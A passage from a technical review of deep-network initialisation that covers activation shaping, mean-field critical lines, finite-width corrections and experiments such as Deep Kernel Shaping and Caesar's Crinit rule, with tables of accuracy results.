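One can also centre a network without changing the activation function, by starting each bias at −(1/2) Σ_j W_ij, as in the single-neuron chain with w = 4 and b = −2. This network initially computes the same function as one with a centred activation function, but it trains differently. Because logistic activations are all positive, all the weights into a neuron move in the same direction for any one example. Subtracting 1/2 from the logistic function removes this restriction, and the network then trains exactly like a tanh network, apart from constant factors in the learning rates.

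### Weights with a negative mean

Yilmaz and Poli keep the logistic function and change the mean of the weights. They draw each weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and mean −8/n, or −1 if n is below 8. Their calculation follows the average error signal of a layer, which each step back multiplies by about

n × (mean weight) × (mean slope).

With zero-mean weights, this average vanishes immediately. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the mean weight must exceed 4/n in size to keep the average from shrinking. The chosen size, 8/n, leaves a margin. The sign of the mean also matters, because a positive mean makes high activations produce still higher ones in later layers until all neurons saturate near 1, while a negative mean pushes activations down whenever they rise.

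They compared this method with the three zero-mean initializations on six small classification tasks of 128 to 3,186 examples. The networks had 10 hidden layers of 10 neurons or 15 hidden layers of 100, and each result is a median over 30 runs. Networks initialized with a weight variance of 0.01 or with the Glorot rule did not learn any task in any run. Kumar's rule worked on nearly all of them, but usually only after several thousand epochs. With the negative mean, the loss began to fall at once, and on the iris data the networks reached 80% accuracy within tens of epochs. The one exception was a logic task at 15 layers, which networks using either Kumar's rule or the negative mean did not finish learning in 10,000 epochs.

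This is good evidence that a deep logistic network can train with plain gradient descent, but the method does not fix the propagation problem in general. The constant part of each weight matrix passes on only the sum of the activations going forward and only the sum of the error signals going back, so it preserves one number per input. In every other direction the random part of the weights still shrinks signals, by a factor of at least 4 per layer in the networks Yilmaz and Poli trained. One number may be enough to start learning on small tasks, but they did not test harder ones or compare their method with tanh or a centred logistic function. They also acknowledge that their theory does not explain why Kumar's rule works after a long delay.

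The Yilmaz–Poli (2022) initialisation method is specific to the logistic function. In *Incorrect Application of Yilmaz–Poli (2022) Initialisation Method in dePater–Mitici 2023 paper*, Poli and Yilmaz (2023) objected when other researchers applied it to different networks. The method gave no speed-up with tanh. Poli and Yilmaz argue that it makes most ReLU neurons output zero, because negative weights on positive inputs produce negative pre-activations.

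### Bias towards one class

A built-in bias also affects what the network predicts before training. Suppose one passes many inputs through a single random network. Each neuron's pre-activation scatters around an average of its own, its centre. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, study the ratio γ between the variance of the centres and the variance of the scatter. If γ is large in the output layer, one output is higher than the other for almost every input, and an untrained two-class network assigns nearly everything to one class. If γ is below 1, the classes tend to be balanced. Bassi and colleagues prove that, for unrelated inputs of equal size in a very wide network,

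c = γ/(1 + γ),

so the correlation between two inputs also measures this initial bias.

The logistic function has a mean output of 1/2, which gives the centres a variance of at least σ_w²/4, while the scatter has a variance below σ_w²/4. The ratio of these variances, γ, is therefore above 1 after the first layer for any weight and bias variances, so no logistic network starts out balanced. With σ_w² = 1 and a settled signal, one layer raises the correlation of two unrelated inputs from 0 to 0.94, so γ is 17. If this were the output layer, the median two-class network would assign 99.7% of inputs to the same class.

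Such a bias need not prevent learning. The correlation also tends to 1 with depth on the critical line, so critical networks are strongly biased too. Bassi and colleagues argue that training soon removes the bias on the critical line because the gradients are stable there, whereas in the ordered phase the gradients vanish and the bias persists.

Bassi and colleagues trained 100-layer tanh networks of width 1,000 to separate two groups of clothing images. Networks initialised at the critical point were the most biased at the start and learned fastest. Those initialised in the chaotic phase started balanced and did poorly. Those initialised in the ordered phase seemed to catch up eventually, in a sudden jump that the researchers attribute partly to the Adam optimiser. They did not test logistic networks.

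They conclude that a biased starting point is best. But in these experiments the bias changes together with the stability of the gradients, so the results do not show that bias itself helps. The conclusion also relies on the infinite-depth limit. Under Hayou and colleagues' rule β_q ≈ L, the correlation between two unrelated inputs rises only to about 0.43 by the last layer of a deep tanh network. That corresponds to γ ≈ 0.75, so a network can start on the critical line and still be roughly balanced between classes.

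## Changing the shape of the activation

Centring and rescaling the logistic function, which otherwise loses its signal within a few layers, makes it train like tanh. Similar changes can also improve tanh. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau kept the activation φ fixed and looked for good weight and bias variances. Later researchers also adjusted φ, mostly by making it closer to linear. This helps signals propagate, but a network with purely linear activations can compute only linear functions.

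### A linear range around zero

For an odd activation function φ on the critical line, the largest distance between the correlation map f(c) and the identity, over c between 0 and 1, is σ_b²/q*. Hayou and colleagues reduced this ratio by lowering σ_b, which also shrinks the signal. In *Activation function design for deep networks* (2021), Murray, Abrol and Tanner instead widened the range in which φ is exactly linear.

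They study continuous odd functions that equal kx between −a and a, never exceed ka in size and never have a slope steeper than k. The simplest example is a stretched hard tanh, a straight line cut off at ±a. They prove that on the critical line

|f(c) − c| < (8/π)^(1/3) (σ_b²/a²)^(1/3) for c between 0 and 1.

The relative variance of φ′², which spreads out the singular values of an orthogonal network's Jacobian, also tends to zero as σ_b²/a² does. Both results hold whatever φ does beyond ±a, so the shape of the tails matters little before training. The bound on f is loose. For stretched hard tanh with σ_b² = 1, the largest distance is 0.42 at a = 1. At a = 10 it is 0.039, while the bound is 0.29.

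The ratio σ_b²/a² has a simple origin. Stretched hard tanh is aφ(x/a), where φ is the ordinary hard tanh. Substituting z = au in the layer equation gives

u_i^l = Σ_j W_ij^l φ(u_j^(l−1)) + b_i^l/a.

This is an ordinary hard tanh network with bias variance σ_b²/a², apart from a factor 1/a on its inputs and a factor a on its outputs. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) notes the same equivalence for networks without biases. Before training, widening the linear range is therefore equivalent to reducing the bias variance. Murray and colleagues object to a small σ_b partly because the signal fades with depth, but in their networks the signal is just as small relative to the linear range. Training can still differ, since the biases in the equivalent network learn a² times more slowly.

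To test the theory, Murray and colleagues trained networks of 20 to 200 layers, each 400 neurons wide, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The linear range a was 1, 2, 5 or 10, the bias variance ran from 10⁻⁴ to 1, and the weight variance followed the critical line. The best a grew with the bias variance, as expected if σ_b²/a² is what matters, but the largest a was not always best. The widest range worked best early in training but held the network back later. They suggest that such a network can get stuck near its starting point and remain a nearly linear map. In a preliminary experiment, they shrank a from 10 to 2 over the first 30 epochs, which looked promising at most depths and bias variances.

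The kinks of hard tanh eventually make correlations converge faster, but a wide linear range postpones this. Murray and colleagues conclude that a good initialization doesn't require a smooth activation function.

### Deep Kernel Shaping

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, adjust a given activation function with four constants:

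φ̂(x) = γ(φ(αx + β) + δ).

Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, computes the constants from the network's architecture before training and then keeps them fixed. The weights start out orthogonal with σ_w² = 1, the biases start at zero, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. Four conditions determine the four constants:

- F(1) = 1, so the signal variance stays at 1;
- F′(1) = 1, so small errors in the signal's size neither grow nor shrink;
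- f(0) = 0, so unrelated inputs stay unrelated;
- the correlation map of the whole network has a slope of ζ at c = 1, where ζ is a chosen number above 1, usually 1.5.

In a plain stack of L layers, the slope of the whole map at c = 1 is χ1^L. With ζ = 1.5 and 100 layers, χ1 is 1.5^(1/100) ≈ 1.004, so the network starts just inside the chaotic phase. The third condition makes this unavoidable, because a convex map through (0, 0) and (1, 1) has a slope greater than 1 at c = 1 unless it is the identity.

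Chaos this mild does little harm, because convexity alone guarantees that a correlation between 0 and 1 falls by at most 1/3 over the whole network. In a 100-layer tanh network, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.5, whereas it rises to about 0.7 under the rule β_q ≈ L.

For that tanh network, the constants are α = 0.090, β = −0.560, γ = 14.9 and δ = 0.505. The small α confines the pre-activations to a short, nearly straight piece of the curve, and γ restores their size. The shift β is used to meet the second condition. In unshifted tanh, saturation keeps F′ below χ1. Away from the origin, the curve also bends in one direction, which makes the variance map steeper. Expanding F for small α shows that the two effects balance where tanh(β) = ±1/2, or β ≈ ±0.55, close to the computed value.

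The four constants can turn tanh and the logistic function into the same φ̂. Martens and colleagues report that the method works well even with the logistic function.

### The price of a good correlation map

How close f comes to the identity and how close φ comes to a straight line are almost the same question. Martens and colleagues take the part of φ that no multiple of x can account for, under a standard Gaussian input, and define ν as its root-mean-square size relative to that of φ. For a layer with signal variance 1 and no biases, they prove that

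ν²/4 ≤ max |f(c) − c| ≤ 2ν².

So an activation function that is strongly curved over the range of its typical inputs cannot leave correlations nearly unchanged from one layer to the next.

Making φ more linear in this way does not reduce the set of functions the network can represent, because the weights and biases of the neighbouring layers can undo α, β, γ and δ. But gradient descent may never move them far enough to do so. Martens and colleagues give the extreme example of ReLU(x + a) − a with a = 10¹⁰⁰. A network with this activation function has a perfect correlation map and can in principle compute anything a ReLU network can. In practice it stays linear throughout training, because its weights would have to change by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ to reach the kink.

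The constant ζ guards against this failure by requiring a minimum amount of curvature. In networks with 100 layers, values of ζ from 1.01 to 100 all gave competitive training speeds, with the best results at 1.5. Within this range, larger values tended to speed up training slightly, while smaller ones slightly improved results on new data. Training was much slower at 1.001 and 10,000.

Even at ζ = 1.5, the network has little total curvature at initialization. According to the same paper, a single ReLU layer followed by layer normalization, which centres and rescales its outputs, has a correlation map with f(0) = 0 and a slope of 1.47 at c = 1. By this measure, a shaped 100-layer network is initially about as nonlinear as one such layer.

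### Tailored rectifiers and residual networks

Deep Kernel Shaping works less well for ReLU. Scaling the input of ReLU only scales its output, so α adds nothing that γ cannot do, and three useful constants cannot meet four conditions. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, use the leaky ReLU instead, which has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope r for negative ones. After rescaling, its variance map is F(q) = q for every q, and its correlation map is

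f(c) = c + (1−r)²/(π(1+r²)) · (√(1−c²) − c arccos c).

The slope at c = 1 is always 1, so the only remaining choice is r. Zhang and colleagues set r so that two unrelated inputs have a correlation of η = 0.9 or 0.95 at the network's output. For η = 0.9, r is about 0.43 in a plain stack of 50 layers and about 0.57 in one of 100. They call the result a tailored rectifier.

For smooth functions such as tanh, they keep the four constants of Deep Kernel Shaping but replace the last two conditions with f′(1) = 1 and f″(1) = τ/L. Since f″(1) = 2/β_q, this gives β_q = 2L/τ. They tried τ between 0.2 and 0.5, so β_q was 4 to 10 times the depth. The method therefore follows the rule of Hayou and colleagues with a larger constant, but it sets β_q by reshaping φ, without random biases.

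They tested these methods on ImageNet, over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The benchmark was the residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network with batch normalization and shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. The other networks had the same architecture without shortcuts or normalization. The table gives validation accuracy in percent after 90 epochs. The unshaped networks rely only on the choice of initial variances. K-FAC is an optimiser that adapts its steps to an estimate of the loss function's curvature.

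| | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, unshaped | 72.6 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 41.6 |
| tailored rectifier | 74.6 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| tanh, unshaped | 70.6 | 55.7 | 69.2 | 54.0 |
| tanh, Zhang and colleagues' conditions | 73.1 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| tanh, Deep Kernel Shaping | 72.9 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 69.8 |
| standard ResNet | 76.4 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

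Reshaping raised the accuracy of tanh networks by 14 to 16 percentage points under SGD and by 2 to 4 under K-FAC. It barely mattered which of the two sets of conditions tanh met. Tanh was one or two points less accurate than the tailored rectifier in most comparisons.

No plain network matched the ResNets at 90 epochs. With K-FAC and 180 epochs, the tailored rectifier's gap to the ResNets shrank to 0.6 points at 50 layers and 1.7 at 101. SGD needed just over twice as many epochs as K-FAC to reach the same accuracy at 50 layers. Reshaping the activation largely stopped accuracy from falling with depth. At 90 epochs, however, the extra layers did not improve the plain networks, while they improved the ResNets by about 1.5 points.

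The unshaped tanh baseline may be weaker than it should be. The paper gives its setting as (σ_w, σ_b) = (1.302, 0.02), which it attributes to Hayou and colleagues, but this point is in the chaotic phase. At that σ_w, the critical σ_b is about 0.2, so 0.02 may be a misprint. Even at 0.2, β_q would be only about 7, far below the depth of either network. Zhang and colleagues also tried the end of the critical line, (1, 0), and settings chosen for dynamical isometry, but the results were worse. Moving to the nearly linear end of the line was therefore not enough to match reshaping.

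### Flattening tanh as the network grows

The calculations above assume infinite width. Li and colleagues let the depth grow in proportion to the width n and asked how fast the activation function must straighten. They replace φ with sφ(x/s), where φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1. For tanh,

s tanh(x/s) ≈ x − x³/(3s²),

so a larger s makes the function straighter.

They prove that s must grow in proportion to √n. Each random layer changes the size of the signal by a random relative amount of order 1/√n, and over n layers these changes add up to order 1. The curvature of φ causes a relative change of order 1/s² per layer, which also adds up to order 1 over n layers if s is proportional to √n. The limit is degenerate if s grows more slowly, and the network becomes linear if s grows faster.

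At the right rate, the signal variance V follows a random process in which the curvature contributes a drift proportional to

(¾φ″(0)² + φ‴(0)) · V(V−1).

The signal can explode at a finite depth if the bracket is positive, but almost surely never does if it is zero or negative. The bracket is −2 for tanh and −1/2 for the logistic function after centring and scaling to slope 1, so both are safe. Softplus, log(1+eˣ), needs its input shifted by at least ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 to be safe. For a 100-layer softplus network, Deep Kernel Shaping had given a shift of 0.41 numerically.

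In this limit, correlations in a shaped network with an odd activation such as tanh behave as they do in a linear network. Since φ″(0) = 0, the nonlinearity changes the covariance of two inputs by the same factor as the product of their sizes, so it cancels out of the correlation and affects only the size of the signal.

Mean-field theory gives a much smaller s. At signal variance 1, the shaped tanh has β_q ≈ s⁴/2, so the rule β_q ≈ L requires s ≈ (2L)^(1/4), or about 3.8 for 100 layers. Setting s = √n at width 100 gives s = 10 and β_q ≈ 5,000. The two prescriptions apply to different regimes, since mean-field theory assumes that the network is much wider than it is deep. Li and colleagues analyse only untrained networks, so their theory does not show which value of s trains better.

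### Universality classes

The bracket in the drift formula can also be used to group activation functions. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* borrows the term "universality class" from physics for functions whose critical networks behave alike after many layers. "Critical" here has the book's strict meaning, that χ⊥ and χ∥ both equal 1. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) uses the same definition.

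For a smooth function with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) ≠ 0, set σ_b = 0 and σ_w² = 1/φ′(0)². Expanding the variance map near zero gives

q → q + a₁q²,  a₁ = φ‴(0)/φ′(0) + ¾(φ″(0)/φ′(0))².

The sign of a₁ determines the class.

| Class | a₁ | Examples | Signal variance when small |
|---|---|---|---|
| scale-invariant | 0 | ReLU, leaky ReLU | constant |
| stable | negative | tanh (−2), sin (−1), centred logistic (−1/2) | falls as 1/(\|a₁\|l) |
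| half-stable | positive | Swish (3/4), GELU, a close relative of Swish | grows |

ReLU has a kink at zero, so the expansion does not apply to it, but its variance map is a straight line. Smooth odd S-shaped functions normally belong to the stable class because their slope is greatest at the origin. Hard tanh falls between the classes. It is linear near zero, so every term of the expansion after the first vanishes, and its signal fades more slowly than any power of the depth.

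*Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also works from the activation's behaviour near zero. It lists the Taylor coefficients of φ² at zero and four effective couplings that govern the mean-field dynamics once corrections from the central limit theorem are included.

### Mixing tanh and Swish

Lesser and Chowdhury asked whether one can move continuously from one class to another. In their networks, each neuron is at random either a Swish neuron, with probability p, or a tanh neuron, and keeps that function throughout training. In a wide layer, the mean squared activation is then the weighted average of the two separate values. For small q these are q/4 + (3/16)q² for Swish and q − 2q² for tanh, so the quadratic terms cancel when

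(3/16)p − 2(1−p) = 0,  or p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91.

Below this fraction the signal shrinks with depth, and above it the signal grows. At the critical fraction, the signal stays steady, as in a ReLU network, but all the neurons are smooth. Lesser and Chowdhury recommend this network for applications that need second derivatives, such as physics-informed networks, although they did not test it on them.

The balance is only approximate, because the cubic terms do not cancel. The critical fraction therefore depends on the size of the input, whereas a ReLU network needs no adjustment for input size. In simulations with 20 layers of 500 neurons, the critical fraction was about 0.83 for an input variance of 1 and about 0.89 for a variance of 0.05.

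Mixing also does little to solve the second problem of depth, the merging of different inputs. For an input variance of 1 and p = 0.83, the mixture has a β_q of only about 4, much like tanh at σ_w² = 2. The individual neurons remain curved even when the drift in the signal's size is cancelled, and this curvature drives correlations towards 1.

The training experiments do not test depth, because Lesser and Chowdhury trained networks with only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and averaged over 100 random starts for each of 30 mixing fractions on MNIST and 10 on Fashion-MNIST. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate fraction on both datasets, and that fraction was closer to 0.83 on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, pure tanh and pure Swish both did worse than almost every mixture. But signals barely drift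 over two layers, and according to their own analysis, shallow networks gain little from tuning p. The advantage of mixing may come simply from having two kinds of neuron.

In a further experiment that fits that reading, Lesser and Chowdhury trained larger networks, with four hidden layers of 512 to 1,024 neurons, on Fashion-MNIST with random labels on half of the training images. Networks made mostly of tanh neurons memorised the wrong labels fastest and lost the most test accuracy. Mixtures near the critical fraction reached their peak accuracy sooner than networks dominated by Swish and kept it longer than those dominated by tanh. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute the mixtures' results partly to saturation, which stops tanh neurons from producing the large activations that memorising requires, while the Swish neurons still pass gradients.

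## What changes in networks of finite width

The infinite-width formulas ignore random errors in each layer's averages over its N neurons. These errors are of relative order 1/√N. A single one hardly matters, but they compound from layer to layer.

A linear network without biases shows how fast the errors accumulate. Each layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by σ_w² times the average of N squared standard Gaussians. That average has mean 1 and variance 2/N, so the logarithm of the squared length gains a variance of about 2/N per layer, or 2L/N over L layers. With 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the squared length typically ends within a factor of 1.6 of its central value. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the factor is 4. The spread depends only on the ratio of depth to width.

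### The mean and the typical network

The errors also shift the result in one direction. Caesar explains this with a product of random factors. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1, so the average over many networks stays the same. But 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so in a typical network the squared distance falls by 1% every two layers. The median falls to 0.6 of its starting value after 100 layers and to 0.007 after 1,000, when only about 5% of networks are still above their starting value. The average stays the same because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1.

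Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the mean of the logarithm gives the typical value. If a factor is 1+ε, where ε is small and has mean zero, the mean of ln(1+ε) is about −½ Var ε. In the linear network Var ε is 2/N. With σ_w² = 1, the mean squared length stays constant, but the typical squared length shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/N) per layer. Keeping the typical length steady requires σ_w² ≈ 1 + 1/N. Several researchers had already derived this correction, but according to Caesar it has not been adopted in practice.

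In *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog distinguish the theoretical variance of the pre-activations, which standard initialization rules hold constant, from the variance measured on a finite dataset, which departs further from the theoretical value as depth increases.

### The distance between two inputs as a random walk

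Let D^l be the mean squared difference between the pre-activations that two similar inputs produce at layer l of one particular network. The next layer changes its logarithm by

ln D^(l+1) − ln D^l = ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j^l)² η_j²],

where η_j is the difference at neuron j, rescaled to have variance 1. At infinite width the bracket equals E[φ′²], every step equals ln χ1, and ln D follows a straight line. At finite width the steps vary, and ln D performs a random walk. Caesar calculated its average step, the drift, and the variance that it gains per layer:

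drift = ln χ1 + a1/N,  variance per layer = b1/N.

(This a1 is not the coefficient that sorts activation functions into universality classes.)

The largest part of a1 comes from the rule for ln(1+ε). The bracket has a relative variance of (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/N, where the 3 is the fourth moment of the Gaussian η_j. Its contribution to a1 is

−½ (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1).

E[φ′⁴] is at least E[φ′²]², so this part of a1 is at most −1. It equals −1 for a linear network and −5/2 for ReLU. The other parts of a1 arise because the signal variance fluctuates from layer to layer, which changes the slopes, and because the difference between the inputs becomes slightly aligned with the signal. For tanh on the critical line at σ_b² = 0.05, the full values are a1 = −1.68 and b1 = 3.99.

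Caesar checked these formulas with simulations that need no weight matrices. Given one layer, the pairs of pre-activations in the next are exactly Gaussian, so the simulations only compute their variances and covariance and draw new pairs. For tanh at widths 64 and 256 and q* between 0.02 and 1, the measured drift was within about two percent of the formula. The formula failed for small signals at width 16, where it gives a1 = −1.02 at q* = 0.02 but the simulated value was −0.64. A small signal takes many layers to settle, so its fluctuations add up before they die out. For tanh, the formula therefore requires q* well above 1/(2N).

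### The critical line moves to larger weights

Since a1 is negative, a network on the infinite-width critical line is slightly ordered. To stop the typical distance from shrinking, ln χ1 must equal −a1/N, which requires larger weights. At a fixed bias variance, the weight variance must rise by

Δσ_w² = −a1 / (N ∂ln χ1/∂σ_w²).

For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the formula puts the critical σ_w² 7.9/N above its infinite-width value of 1.761. The coefficient is large because larger weights push more neurons into saturation, so increasing σ_w² by 0.1 raises ln χ1 by only about 0.02. At width 64 the formula gives a critical σ_w² of 1.884, and the simulated shift was 13% larger than predicted. At width 1,000 the predicted shift is only 0.008.

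The shift is larger near the end of the critical line at (1, 0). Without random biases, ln χ1 is approximately (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so it barely changes with σ_w² near 1, and the critical point moves by an amount of order 1/√N, to σ_w² ≈ 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256. With orthogonal weights, which remove the fluctuations of the weight matrix, the measured shifts were about a quarter as large.

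Squared gradients have the same distribution over networks as small squared distances, so the shift applies to them too. At width 64 and σ_b² = 0.05, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width line and 0.83 times on the shifted line. The mean ratio on the infinite-width line was 1.6, although three quarters of the networks had a ratio below 0.43.

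Schoenholz and colleagues used networks of width 300. At that width and σ_b² = 0.05, the drift on the infinite-width line is −1.68/300 per layer, so the typical squared gradient has a depth scale of about 180 layers rather than an infinite one. The effect is mild in the 200-layer networks of the same width that Hayou and colleagues trained. Near their recommended point, a1 is about −1.1, so the typical squared gradient roughly halves over the whole depth.

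Within a single network, the distance also changes by different amounts for different pairs of inputs. Caesar sent 200 pairs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 neurons. About 40% of the variance in the final ln D was common to all pairs in a network, and 60% was specific to the pair. The distance shrank for 93% of the pairs.

### Why earlier results disagreed

After many layers ln D is roughly Gaussian, and for a Gaussian X the mean of e^X is e^(E[X]) times e^(Var X/2). On the infinite-width critical line, the mean squared distance therefore changes at a rate of about (a1 + b1/2)/N per layer. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 this rate is +0.32/N, so the mean grows while the typical value shrinks. The squared distance averaged over networks is critical at a weight variance roughly 1.5/N smaller than in the infinite-width theory, whereas the typical network is critical at a larger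 one. The estimate is rough because rare networks in the tail of the distribution determine the mean.

Caesar uses this difference to explain a disagreement in the literature. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, described random networks with quantum field theory and expanded in powers of depth divided by width. They found corrections to the depth over which correlations survive, but no shift of the critical point. They advised scepticism about this conclusion because "the theory breaks down at the critical point itself". Their expansion is valid only in a part of the ordered phase that shrinks as the network approaches criticality.

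Tamai and colleagues found in simulations that finite width shifts the transition to chaos. They followed small differences through 100,000 layers of tanh networks with σ_b = 0.3 and measured their average logarithmic growth rate. In the narrowest networks the rate stayed negative at every weight variance they tried, so these networks showed no chaotic phase. In wider networks the rate became positive as the weight variance increased, and when the width was large this happened near the infinite-width critical point.

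According to Caesar, a simulation of a single network shows the typical distance, while the field theory gives averages over networks. A displaced critical point is also hard to see in a series in powers of l/N. A displacement of order 1/N multiplies the distance by e^(cl/N) = 1 + cl/N + …, for some constant c, which at a fixed depth looks like a small correction to the distance. The displacement becomes visible only when one sums the whole series. This convincingly explains why the results can coexist, but Grosvenor and Jefferson followed one input across layers rather than the distance between two inputs, and Caesar did not redo their calculation.

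#### Inputs that are far apart

Tamai and colleagues also measured the average gap g = 1−c between two orthogonal inputs at the critical point. Over 10,000 networks at each width from 50 to 400, it followed

dg/dl = −(μ/N) g − g²/β_q,

with μ ≈ 0.66 at σ_b = 0.3. The quadratic term is the infinite-width law, and the linear term is the effect of finite width. They concluded that the infinite-width theory is a good approximation when N is at least μL. They obtained μ by fitting and left its calculation open.

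In this case finite width makes even the average fall faster, although the average of a very small distance grows. The quadratic term, −g²/β_q, is a likely reason, because it acts most strongly on the networks in which g happens to be large, and those networks keep the average high. Since μ describes an average of finite gaps, it need not equal |a1|, which is about 1.8 at this setting.

#### A ragged boundary

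D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, mapped the boundary between the phases by sending two unrelated inputs through 1,000-layer erf networks and recording the final distance between them for a million combinations of σ_w and σ_b. At width 1,000, fully connected, convolutional and other structured networks all had nearly the same boundary, apart from deviations at small σ_b. At width 100, magnifying the boundary revealed ever finer detail. They estimated its fractal dimension at about 1.85 for fully connected networks, between 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area. For gradients in networks with 400 layers of 50 neurons, the estimate was about 1.6.

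The exact dimensions deserve some caution, because D'Inverno and colleagues computed the dimension for many threshold distances and reported the largest. The random walk still makes a ragged boundary plausible. With b1 near 4, the logarithm of a small distance has a standard deviation of about 6 after 1,000 layers of width 100, so near the line one network can lose a difference that another amplifies.

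### Caesar's rule for the operating point

A network of finite width still has a whole critical line to choose from. For the rate at which similarities collapse along it, Caesar uses the constant

κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″²].

On the infinite-width line, where σ_w² = 1/E[φ′²], κ is exactly 1/β_q.

To find out how large κL may be, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, with gaps between 0.001 and 1, through the same tanh network and compared their gaps before and after. Caesar then fitted a smooth curve to the logarithms of the gaps, treating the curve as signal and the scatter around it as noise. This gives an estimate, in bits, of how much the output reveals about the similarity of the inputs. The estimate is only a proxy, since it treats the scatter as Gaussian noise.

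In 40-layer networks, the information stayed constant from the smallest signals up to q* of about 0.1 to 0.3 and then fell. The constant level matched that of a linear network of the same width, so a small signal does not get lost in the finite-width noise. This level depended only on N/L, roughly as ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits. With 40 layers, it was 0.8 bits at width 64 and 2.0 at width 512, compared with 0.4 and 1.2 for a critical ReLU network.

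The fall began at κL ≈ 2, where the range of ln g had shrunk by 1 between input and output. Caesar's rule is to choose the largest q* within this limit, because a larger signal makes the network more nonlinear. This means β_q ≈ L/2, which is the rule of Hayou and colleagues with half the constant. It gives q* = 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

For 32 layers, Caesar chooses σ_b ≈ 0.11 on the infinite-width line, above the 0.08 that did best at 30 layers in the grid search of Hayou and colleagues. In Caesar's training scans, a shrinkage of ln g between 0.5 and 1 worked best, so the limit of 1 is at the upper end of that range.

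### Training tests at width 64

Caesar combined the operating point with the width correction in an initialization called Crinit. It takes q* from the rule above and sets

σ_w² = e^(−a1/N)/E[φ′²],  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ²].

If this would make the bias variance negative, as it does for 96 layers of width 64, Crinit uses the critical point without random biases, σ_w² = 1.31. It also draws the first layer's weights with a smaller variance than usual, so that the first hidden layer starts at the steady value q*.

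The main test is the MNIST experiment discussed earlier for its failures at 96 layers. It used 100 tanh networks of width 64 for each rule and depth. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how many 96-layer networks reached 85% training accuracy.

| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers | Reached 85% (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w² = 1, no bias | 94.4 | 71.3 | 10 |
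| σ_w² = 1.016 (typical length steady), no bias | 94.5 | 74.4 | 18 |
| infinite-width critical line, same operating rule | 95.1 | 89.3 | 88 |
| Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 | 91 |
| orthogonal, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 100 |
| orthogonal, infinite-width critical line | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |
| orthogonal, Crinit | 95.8 | 95.5 | 100 |

At 96 layers, moving from σ_w² = 1 to the chosen point on the infinite-width line raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. The width correction added about one more point, which is within the statistical error. Caesar repeated the comparison at 32 layers with 1,000 networks for each rule. The difference in accuracy was 0.006 ± 0.016 points, and Crinit reached 85% training accuracy in 4% fewer steps. At 96 layers, orthogonal weights raised accuracy far more than the width correction did.

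#### The effect of the first layer

Further runs on Fashion-MNIST tested why smaller initial weights in the first layer help. Under stochastic gradient descent, the size of a step does not depend on the size of the weight, so smaller weights change faster in relative terms. In 96-layer networks, the smaller first-layer weights raised validation accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6% after four epochs. Shrinking the input instead, which produces the same small signal without the larger relative steps, gave 82.5%. So the improvement comes from the first layer's faster learning rather than the smaller initial signal.

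The first layer affects how Crinit compares with other rules. Caesar tuned the weight variance of the standard rules, or the slope of a leaky ReLU, on a validation set. Over twelve combinations of network type, depth and training time, Crinit beat the best tuned rule in eight and tied in four. With the standard first layer, Crinit won two, tied nine and lost one. A tuned tanh network without biases matched Crinit when it had the same first layer.

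#### Evidence for the shifted line

The tuned weight variances for tanh networks without biases were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the finite-width critical value of 1.31 and well above the infinite-width value of 1. But training accuracy does not peak sharply at the critical value. In 96-layer networks of width 32, accuracy rose until σ_w² was about 1 + 2/N and then stayed flat up to 1.5. At 96 layers, moving a network to the shifted critical line at a fixed bias variance lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 87.9%, because it also increased q* and so made similarities collapse faster. The simulations of random networks are much stronger evidence for the shift than the training results.

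Caesar also halved the width to 32, which doubles the correction. At 32 layers the two critical-line rules had equal accuracy, but Crinit needed 11% fewer steps. At 96 layers both did poorly, and Crinit reached 66.0% while the infinite-width point reached 68.4%. When a network is three times as deep as it is wide, no non-negative bias variance satisfies both requirements. On the infinite-width line the typical squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 37, while the shifted critical point without biases compresses ln g by 1.9, almost twice the limit. At this depth and width, a leaky ReLU with its slope adjusted to the depth reached 89.4%, averaged over the 78 of 100 networks that did not diverge.

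### Starting near a multiple of the identity

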